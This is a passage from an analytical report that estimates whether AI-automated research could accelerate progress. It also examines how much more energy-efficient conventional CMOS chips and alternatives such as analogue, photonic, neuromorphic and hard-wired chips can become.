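Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra compute, which gives a return of 3.45.

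| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

In 49% of the simulations, both returns were above 1 and progress accelerated. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

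The high return for capability is somewhat uncertain. Only 15 of the tasks that people completed under timed conditions took more than four hours, and the estimate of how quickly the remaining work shrinks as AI's horizon lengthens depends on those 15. Short research tasks can also be difficult. Deciding whether to abandon a line of research may take an hour, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at it. If a longer horizon alone doesn't enable AI to do such tasks, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than Tadepalli's estimate implies.

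Efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and how fast it is improving is the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

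The central estimate of efficiency progress is a weighted average of four very different figures. Half the weight goes to the price of using open models to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2x a year, which on its own would give a return of about 1.4. Another figure counts only training improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. These added up to 2.6x in eleven years, which would give a return of 0.1. This isn't the right measure either, because it covers the cost of training rather than of running AI researchers, but it shows how much the estimated return could change.

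Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, so his 49% figure doesn't account for the main objection to an explosion. By a rough calculation from his numbers, counting this compute as a research input raises the growth in total inputs from 2.4x to about 3.2x a year and lowers the return for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.8. Other omissions make an explosion look less likely. His model treats AI systems that choose research projects better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation.

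### How strong is the loop now?

The estimates so far are for a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to ask whether the loop can already sustain itself.

Algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If the returns to research are 1, researchers need about 15% more effort after each one-point gain to keep improving at the same rate. AI-driven research can sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher supplies that extra effort. If the returns are 0.5, the model would have to supply 31% more effort.

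Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become about 12 times as productive. The 4x figure is probably too high, and it covers only the human part of research. Kwa's estimate of 2.5x, for help with coding alone, is equivalent to about 6% per point.

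So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, although AI can still speed up progress below that threshold. The doubling in pace that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with this result, since the company's compute was also growing.

An average over 16 points might not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 17% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the research those agents produce may have grown by less.

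Progress could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development that are easy to test, until those parts have little room left to improve. A kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Similarly, if AI can improve the methods behind only half of a training run's cost, the total can fall by at most half until someone improves the rest.

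If the number of chips stopped growing, a burst of this kind lasting months or a few years seems more likely than an acceleration that continued to the limits of software. The central estimates of the returns are only slightly above 1, and accounting for their best-known omission, the compute needed for experiments, would lower them. But the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that an explosion remains a serious possibility.

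## How much more efficient can conventional chips become?

A shortage of compute for experiments would matter less if chips kept improving quickly. AI chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and the best estimate of their physical limit suggests they could become roughly 75 to 130 times more efficient than they are now. At the current pace they would reach that limit in around 14 years, but progress would probably slow before then.

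Almost all chips today use a transistor technology called CMOS. A chip's energy efficiency is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per joule of electricity.

### Current trends

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates, including those in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and *Chip performance per dollar*, with results from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

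| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 40% | 2 years | up to 2024 |
| Operations per joule, leading AI supercomputers | 34% | 2.4 years | 2019 to 2025 |
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 36% | 2.3 years | 2016 to 2025 |
| The same, for chips in leading AI supercomputers | 60% | 1.5 years | 2019 to 2025 |
| Performance per dollar, all AI chips sold | 49% (range 36% to 66%) | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |

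Epoch AI's overview *AI energy use* still gave the 40% figure in late 2026. Chips in the leading supercomputers improved faster than chips in general, probably because the supercomputers' owners bought the best ones available.

Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A year or two of slow growth is therefore weak evidence that chips are approaching a limit.

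### Which gains can happen again?

Smaller transistors have been the main repeatable source of progress. More of them fit on a chip, and each takes less energy to switch.

Circuits built for matrix arithmetic gave a large one-time gain, though designers can still refine them. Multiplying matrices repeats the same simple step many times, so one set of control circuits can direct many multipliers at once. On Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, the matrix circuits did 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the ordinary ones. From the P100 in 2016 to the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, peak speed rose about 120x for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, but only about 7x for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

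Conventional chips still have some overhead that could be removed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compares a simple 16-bit multiplier, which might need 4,800 transistors, with Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as the multiplier needs.

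Using numbers with fewer bits also makes chips more efficient, but these gains will run out. A basic multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which takes 256 small steps for 16-bit numbers and 16 for 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Over the past decade, developers have moved much of AI training from 32 bits to 16, and some of it to 8. Researchers have proposed methods for training with 4 bits, which can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then 1. Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figure multiplies operations by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't by itself improve a chip's score.

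Some gains in performance per dollar come from avoiding a supplier's profit margin, which a company can do only once. Google's TPU v6e chip gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Some current also leaks through transistors that are switched off. The next table uses Ho and colleagues' rough figures for present chips to show how much energy it takes to process or move one 16-bit number.

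| Action | Energy (trillionths of a joule) | Relative to one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 | 1x |
| Sending the number across the chip | 10 | 64x |
| Reading it from the main memory | 80 | about 530x |
| Sending it to another chip | 16 to 160 | about 110x to 1,070x |

At its peak speed, the H100 uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation in total, so arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the energy. Wires account for a growing share because charging a given length takes about as much energy as it did in 2007, while transistors now use less.

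Moving data also takes time. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, and it uses each one for only one multiplication and one addition. The essay *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture* estimates that generating text takes about 1.6 operations for each byte read, and that Nvidia's H200 could do about 90 times as many in the time it takes to read that byte. Most of the chip's arithmetic circuits would therefore sit idle.

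Serving many users at once saves energy, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. By the figures in the table, the arithmetic uses as much energy as the reading when there are about 270 users. But each conversation also needs stored data that can't be shared between users. This is a particular problem for agents, because their later requests often include much of the earlier conversation, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains. It is less of a problem in training, which processes many tokens together.

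Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. After ten years at those rates, chips would compute about 20 times as fast but read memory only 5.4 times as fast. A program would then have to do almost four times as many calculations with each byte it reads to keep the chip equally busy.

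Recent progress in running agents looks better than this trend suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit compute. The estimate uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The average chip could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as a year earlier.

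A forecast based on peak arithmetic would have underestimated how many AI workers companies could run. Such a forecast could also overestimate the number, if a designer doubled the arithmetic circuits without changing the memory. We can't tell from one year of growth which error will be more common. The 4.6x also shouldn't replace the 5x a year for training compute, because the two figures measure different things.

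*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ widely in how much memory they need relative to arithmetic, so no single index will suit every job. Artificial Analysis takes a more direct approach by measuring how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

### The limit for CMOS

The starting point for an estimate of the limit is the energy needed to erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and the gate keeps no record of which. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

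*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. (Chips that avoid erasing information could in principle use less, but Ho and colleagues leave them out.)

A practical switch needs more energy than Landauer's minimum, because at that level random heat would keep flipping the bits. Ho and colleagues assume 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the minimum. They then estimate how many transistors have to switch for one 4-bit operation. A well-designed 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at each step, so their low estimate is 30. Their high estimate of 3,000 allows for control circuits and assumes little saving from idle transistors.

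The energy lost in wires is

*E*<sub>wires</sub> = *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*<sup>2</sup>

where *C* is the capacitance per metre (how much charge the wire takes per volt), *L* is the average length of a wire, *N* is the number of wires charged per operation and *V* is the supply voltage.

| Quantity | Chips around 2023 | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre (farads) | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
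| Average wire length | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

*N* has the same range as the number of switches, 30 to 3,000. Halving the voltage would cut the loss to a quarter, because voltage is squared. But at very low voltages, leakage starts to waste more energy than the lower voltage saves.

Leakage is otherwise a small problem. A chip the size of the H100 would leak about 520 watts with an older type of transistor, but FinFETs, which have a newer shape, could reduce that to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of the final sum.

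If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses about 5.2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules per operation and wires use about 5.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, which would allow about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a typical value of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Their figure is lower because in many combinations one of the two is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

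That result is for 4-bit numbers. A 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy, so the limit becomes 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving before it reaches that point.

The estimate could be off by about a factor of five in either direction, so the range is roughly 40x to 1,000x. It is optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. An ideal chip would still have to read its memory, so efficiency may improve less for work that depends on memory.

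### How much room is left?

Chips released since the H100 have achieved only a small part of the 207x efficiency gain in the central estimate. Meta's MTIA, which Epoch AI listed in 2024 as the most efficient chip for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, does up to 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, 1.5 times as many as the H100. Nvidia's B200 does 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so if it draws about 1,000 watts, it is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. That would leave a further gain of about 130x. If efficiency instead grew by 40% a year, it would have risen 2.7x in the three years to late 2026, leaving about 75x.

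Energy is still a small part of the cost of compute. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became ten times cheaper but used the same power, electricity would make up half the cost, and energy efficiency would limit how cheap compute could get.

The CMOS limit also leaves room, in principle, for far larger training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year's worth of the world's energy, at 2021 levels, could power about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP on ideal CMOS chips. This is a billion times more than a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but at 5x a year, training compute would grow that much in about 13 years, so its present growth can't continue for that long on CMOS chips.

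### Why progress would slow gradually

Chips improve more slowly as they approach their efficiency limit, because some of the energy used per operation is unavoidable. As engineers remove the rest, the unavoidable part makes up a larger share of what remains.

Suppose chips now use 77 times the minimum energy, and the avoidable part shrinks by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Years from now | Efficiency relative to today | Improvement over the next year |
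|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 39% |
| 5 | 5x | 36% |
| 10 | 21x | 26% |
| 15 | 52x | 10% |
| 20 | 71x | 2% |

This simple case assumes that all the avoidable losses shrink at the same rate, but in practice some are harder to reduce than others. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If they became 200 times more efficient and everything else used as much power as before, the whole data centre would become only about 1.7 times more efficient. Some of the other power goes to cooling, which would need less power as the chips produced less heat, but networks and other processors would also have to become more efficient.

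Computing has already been through one slowdown of this kind. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 (59% growth a year) and about every 2.7 years after that (29% a year). The efficiency of AI chips has since grown by more than 29% a year, partly because of matrix circuits and shorter number formats.

The next slowdown could come earlier than the table suggests. An industry roadmap from 2022 projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If wires shortened in proportion, the energy lost in them would fall by about a fifth over that period. Most further gains would have to come from lower voltages, less overhead and better use of memory, unless manufacturers turned to a different kind of chip.

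## Could a different kind of chip cause a jump?

Chips built only for running AI models can already answer a single user far faster than ordinary AI chips, and they may also make each answer several times cheaper. That would be a real jump in how cheaply models can be run. Chips that compute with analogue currents, light or brain-like pulses could bring larger gains, but no published measurement of a complete system running a large language model comes near the 100x improvement claimed in headlines. None of these designs has been used to train a frontier model.

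### Why a 100x component does not make a 100x computer

Most of the striking claims describe one part of a computer. Suppose that part uses a share *p* of the energy and becomes *s* times as efficient. If everything else stays the same, the computer now uses (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its old energy, so

total gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of energy affected (*p*) | Component 10x better | Component 100x better | Component uses no energy |
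|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

A 10x component that affects 99% of the energy is worth exactly as much as a 100x component that affects 90%.

In an H100 at peak speed, arithmetic uses only about a fifth of the energy, so the chip would be just 1.25 times as efficient if arithmetic used none. Computation's share is even smaller in the brain. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites an estimate that the brain's grey matter spends about 1.67 watts on communication and 0.05 watts on computation. A new chip therefore has to reduce data movement, and most of the designs below try to.

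The formula also applies to cost. Electricity was about 9% of the cost of buying an H100 in 2023 and running it for five years, so a chip with the same price and speed that used a hundredth of the electricity would have cost only about 9% less overall. Efficiency is worth more to a company that can't get enough power for its data centres, but a new chip usually has to be cheap to make as well.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

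The most conventional approach is to keep a model's parameters in SRAM, a type of memory that manufacturers can build on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits. Reading SRAM is fast and takes little energy, but SRAM takes up a lot of space, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

IBM's NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes of memory. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) connected 288 of these chips in a rack that runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model. Each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, and the rack draws 30 kilowatts. Few alternative designs have a power figure for a whole system, so this one is a useful example of the formula. Each card typically draws less than 55 watts, so all 288 draw at most 16 kilowatts, and the servers around them use most of the rest. Even if the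 cards used no energy, the rack would be only about twice as efficient.

The other limit is the number of cards a large model needs. A 120-billion-parameter model needs 440 cards. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700, or 13 racks.

Nvidia sells a similar design called the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. Its software plans every transfer between chips before the work starts, so the chips waste little time coordinating. Nvidia reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model with 100,000 tokens of context. The most popular agents run at about 60 tokens per second, though usually on larger models.

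That test measured speed, not energy. Nvidia advertises up to 35 times the output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but labels the figure a projection. According to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*, the comparison sets the LPX and a rack of new GPUs against a rack of the previous generation, so some of the gain comes from the new GPUs. Large models also need those GPUs for their memory, because at 4 bits per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model fills about eight LPX racks before storing any text.

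The Canadian start-up Taalas goes further and wires the parameters permanently into the chip. Its HC1, which is about as big as an H100, contains one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, who runs the company, claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, with a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the building cost of existing systems. Taalas itself measured the Nvidia chips used in the comparison. It lists the server at 2.5 kilowatts, which implies at most 0.15 joules per token. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas cut most parameters to 3 or 6 bits, and Bajic concedes that this made the answers somewhat worse.

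A hard-wired chip also goes out of date. By Tadepalli's estimate, described earlier, better software cuts the price of a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.2 each year. At that pace, ordinary chips would erase a hard-wired chip's tenfold cost advantage in about two years. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip within two months, and if that holds for large models, customers could replace their chips as models improve. A trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips at HC1's density.

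### Multiplying with currents

An analogue chip can do the multiplication inside the memory itself. Each memory cell stores a weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) as a conductance *G*, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages *V* along the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

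*I*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *G*<sub>ij</sub> *V*<sub>i</sub>

This performs a matrix multiplication in one step without moving the weights. But the chip has to convert digital inputs into voltages and convert the resulting currents back into digital numbers, and small variations between cells make the results noisy.

Until recently such chips also held too few weights for a language model. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Micron largely solved this problem by bonding a logic chip to 3D flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. They reached 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion weights would take up about 0.2 square metres, or about 250 chips the size of an H100, compared with 15 square metres for an earlier IBM design based on phase-change memory.

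The energy result is less impressive. The circuit does up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule, counting only the energy used by the analogue circuit and its supporting electronics. It takes 8-bit inputs, and its errors are about as large as 3-bit weights would cause. Narayanan and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 11 million parameters, using the chip for the matrix multiplications and ordinary software for the rest. The classifier sorted small pictures into ten categories with 95.96% accuracy, against 96.39% in software alone. With 100 categories, accuracy was 76.57% against 79.8%, which suggests the gap may widen on harder tasks.

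Their comparison of rival chips includes one that does 20.7 trillion operations per joule. It holds 64,000 weights and recognises handwritten digits.

Bigger claims for analogue chips tend to depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) claims a 1,000-fold speedup "with future improvements".

### Multiplying with light

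In a photonic chip, beams of light carry the inputs, and optical components that change the beams represent the weights. Light detectors add up the results. Several colours can pass through the same component at once, and light doesn't have to charge a wire to cross the chip. But light is hard to store, so the numbers stay in electronic memory and the chip has to convert them each time it uses them.

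Conversion is expensive for analogue and photonic chips alike. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review from April 2026, gives a formula for the power of a digital-to-analogue converter in which the energy of one conversion doubles with every extra bit:

energy per conversion = *F* × 2<sup>bits</sup>

For very fast converters, *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) puts *F* at about 16 thousandths of a trillionth of a joule on the way in and 50 on the way out. With 8-bit numbers, one conversion in and one out together use about 17 trillionths of a joule.

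A large array spreads the energy used for conversion over more multiplications. An array with *n* rows and *n* columns does *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications but needs only *n* conversions in each direction, so conversion uses 17/*n* trillionths of a joule per multiplication. That is 0.26 trillionths with 64 rows and 0.017 with 1,024. By the figures in the previous section, a digital 8-bit multiplication and addition should take about 0.075. The array therefore needs more than 200 rows for conversion alone to use less energy than the digital operation, before counting the energy used by lasers, memory and everything else. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) compared designs using arrays of only 32 by 32 and found that analogue electronic designs used more energy per operation than digital ones.

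The best-documented photonic processor is from the American company Lightmatter, which described it in *Nature*. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports 65.5 trillion operations per second from 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, in a 16-bit format where blocks of numbers share a scale. The processor ran the image network ResNet, the small language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit electronics. This was a big step for photonics, but the processor performs only about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the H100's figure. In the same article, Lightmatter tells its customers that today's problem is connecting millions of chips, where light would carry data between chips rather than do the computing.

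*LightMat-HP* (2026), another system that combines photonics and electronics, came close to the efficiency of the RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers. Conversion was again a major bottleneck.

Two headlines about a hundredfold gain are easy to misread. *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster* (Zhang) reports that LightGen, an all-optical chip, was 100 times faster and more energy efficient than Nvidia's leading hardware. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025) describes models that generate images and other visual content. Avoiding conversion between steps is a promising way to reduce the main overhead, but the result doesn't carry over to language models, which have to store and look up long stretches of text. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes optical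 links between ordinary electronic chips, not optical arithmetic.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way brain cells communicate. An artificial neuron sends a short pulse, or spike, only when its internal state crosses a threshold, and the chip stores each connection's weight close to the neuron that uses it. If few neurons are active, the chip can skip most of the computation.

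*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip. The model's weights take only three values, so additions can replace the multiplications. The paper estimates that the model uses 0.405 joules per generated token on Loihi 2. A Llama-type model of similar size needed at least 0.719 joules on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices. The estimate comes from a preliminary implementation, and Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights while the Jetson used 16-bit numbers.

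Both machines served one user at a time, which matters a great deal. Running the same 370-million-parameter model for one user, an H100 needed about 25 times as much energy per generated token as Loihi 2, because most of the H100 sat idle. When both chips read a 16,000-token prompt, which the H100 can process in parallel, it used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2. Data centres can usually keep their chips busy, unlike robots or hearing aids.

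Many of the larger claims about spiking networks are estimates rather than measurements. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on spiking language models and Transformers and found that none had measured energy on a neuromorphic chip. Most counted the additions and multiplied by the energy of one addition, which leaves out the energy used to read the weights, send the spikes and keep the chip powered while it waits. With those included, Oh and Lee estimate that three published models would use at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy on Loihi 2. Their simulator underestimated one published Loihi 2 measurement by a factor of 11 to 22, but that error made the chip look more efficient than it was.

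Moving data in and out can also cancel the energy savings. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), the neuromorphic chip SpiNNaker2 used less energy than ordinary processors for the computation, but 10 to 100 times more for the interface. Large language models are also too big for neuromorphic hardware. Each parameter needs its own artificial synapse, and *SpikeToken* (2026) notes that modern models have more parameters than even the largest neuromorphic systems have synapses.

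### Reversible and thermodynamic computing

Reversible computing tries to get below the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it erases nothing. In practice, most of the saving would come from charging wires slowly and then recovering the charge. If a circuit with resistance *R* and capacitance *C* charges to a voltage *V* over a time *t* much longer than *RC*, the energy lost is about

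*E* = (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*<sup>2</sup>

Running a reversible chip ten times as slowly cuts its energy loss to a tenth, but the owner then needs ten chips to do the work of one. At the H100's 2023 price of $30,000, the owner would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible chips would make sense only if chips became extremely cheap compared with electricity.

Thermodynamic computing uses random thermal motion, rather than suppressing it, to push a circuit from state to state. Designers arrange the circuit so that it visits each state with the probability they want. This could be very efficient for models that work by drawing many random samples, but today's language models hardly do that. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations to produce a token and then makes one random choice, so *p* is almost zero unless developers switch to a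 different kind of model.

There seems to be no whole-system measurement of either approach on a language model.

### How the results compare

| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Precision | Run on | What the power figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 1.4 | 16-bit | Most kinds of AI model | Chip at peak speed |
| IBM NorthPole | 3.8 | 4-bit | Language model, 8 billion parameters | Whole rack |
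| Analogue flash (Narayanan and colleagues) | 4.2 | 8-bit inputs, roughly 3-bit weights | Image classifier, 11 million parameters | One circuit |
| Lightmatter | 0.8 | 16-bit, shared scale | ResNet, BERT, Atari | Processor without its server |
| SpiNNaker2 | 2.7 | 8-bit | Conventional neural networks | Chip |

The SpiNNaker2 figure comes from *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) and is the best the chip achieved. Katti and colleagues list 6.4 for the same chip, based on a 2019 source, but the finished hardware fell well short of that early figure.

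Nothing in the table is more than about three times as efficient as the H100, and lower precision explains much of that difference. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 itself reaches about 2.8. (Katti and colleagues give 5.65, a peak figure for networks in which half the weights are zero.) The comparison does put the alternatives at a disadvantage, because they were made with older manufacturing processes and NorthPole's figure includes the servers. Modern versions could be several times better, but a hundredfold advantage would require more than a newer manufacturing process.

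### Running models and training them

These results are all for running already-trained models. Training is harder for new chips because it also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updating all the weights, over and over.

| Design | Best suited to | Main obstacle to training |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM beside the arithmetic | Generating text very fast | Little room for the intermediate results that training stores |
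| Model wired into the chip | Serving one popular model | The weights can't change |
| Analogue memory | Reading long prompts | Slow rewriting, noise, coarse weights |
| Photonic | Large multiplications with weights that rarely change | Precision and conversion |
| Neuromorphic | Sensors and robots | Small capacity and immature software |

The flash chip would be hard to train. To change its weights, engineers have to erase a whole block and then program the cells one by one. Each cell also has only 16 levels, so a change much smaller than one level has no effect, and most changes during training are tiny.

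When a model is running, the gain also depends on whether it is reading a prompt or generating text. Reading a prompt is usually limited by arithmetic, so *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) expects more efficient analogue arithmetic to benefit the whole system. Generating text has traditionally been limited by memory, which reduces the gain. However, agents with long inputs and servers with many simultaneous users are shifting more of the work towards arithmetic.

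Chips that run models cheaply could still make training cheaper, because reinforcement learning runs the model for each attempt at a problem. Suppose half the cost of training goes to reinforcement learning, and 80% of that goes to the attempts. Then *p* is 40%, and chips that run the model ten times as cheaply would make training as a whole about 1.6 times as cheap. The weights change during training, so the chips have to accept new ones quickly. Chips that hold the weights in SRAM can do this, but a Taalas chip can accept only small add-on adjustments.

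Speed may matter more than cost. A million-token attempt at a long task takes nearly three hours at 100 tokens per second. At the LPX's measured speed, it would take under five minutes, not counting time spent running programs or waiting for other tools.

The same goes for AI systems that do research. If they did all of a company's research labour and new chips let the company run ten times as many of them, research would be about 3.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's rule, ignoring duplicated work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would be only about twice as fast, because the extra researchers would still be short of compute for experiments. Chips like the LPX are good at making each system think faster, which avoids some of the duplication. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, faster thinking gave about twice the speed-up that extra copies did.

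New chips could also help more directly, by freeing GPUs for research. If a company uses half its GPUs to run models and moves that work to other chips, it can use up to twice as many GPUs for training and experiments. The company would gain this only once, and only if making the new chips didn't take up factory capacity that would otherwise have produced GPUs.

### From prototype to volume

An alternative chip has to beat the conventional chips that exist when it reaches customers. If conventional chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, they will be 5.4x more efficient in five years. A prototype with a tenfold lead today would then be less than twice as good, and a hundredfold lead would shrink to about 19x. If conventional chips improved more slowly, alternatives would have more time to reach the market.

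The delays can be long. IBM unveiled TrueNorth, its first large brain-inspired chip, in 2014, and eleven years later its successor, NorthPole, was still a research prototype. Customers also take a risk when they buy from a start-up. Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD scoops entire Untether AI chip team* that Untether AI, another Canadian start-up, stopped supplying its chip and supporting its software when AMD hired the start-up's engineers. Cautious buyers will want to know who will maintain the software in five years.

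In *The physics of novel computation*, Perkowitz thinks most of the new approaches may never be widely used, because the world has invested so much in conventional chips. Some can make use of that investment: Physics World notes that Lightmatter and a second team made their photonic processors with standard chip-making techniques. Software is a harder problem for neuromorphic chips, because their programming tools are far behind those for GPUs.

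The strongest counterargument is that demand for running AI is now enormous, and developers can design models around a chip. Redesigning a model can raise *p*, the share of energy that the new component affects. If *p* rises from 50% to 90%, the overall gain from a 100x component rises from 2x to 9x. Abreu and colleagues did something similar when they chose a model without multiplications, and DeBole and colleagues recovered the accuracy lost at 4 bits by training the model a little more. However, the model without multiplications scored slightly worse than a Transformer with similar training, and both examples are far smaller than frontier models. A developer who commits to one chip may also be unable to adopt the next good algorithm.

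Digital designs can reach the market much sooner. Taalas brought out its first chip when the company was about two and a half years old, and Bajic says this took 24 people and $30 million. In August, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own GPUs (AMD, 2026). That same month, Nvidia announced that the LPX, which is also designed to work alongside GPUs, was in full production.

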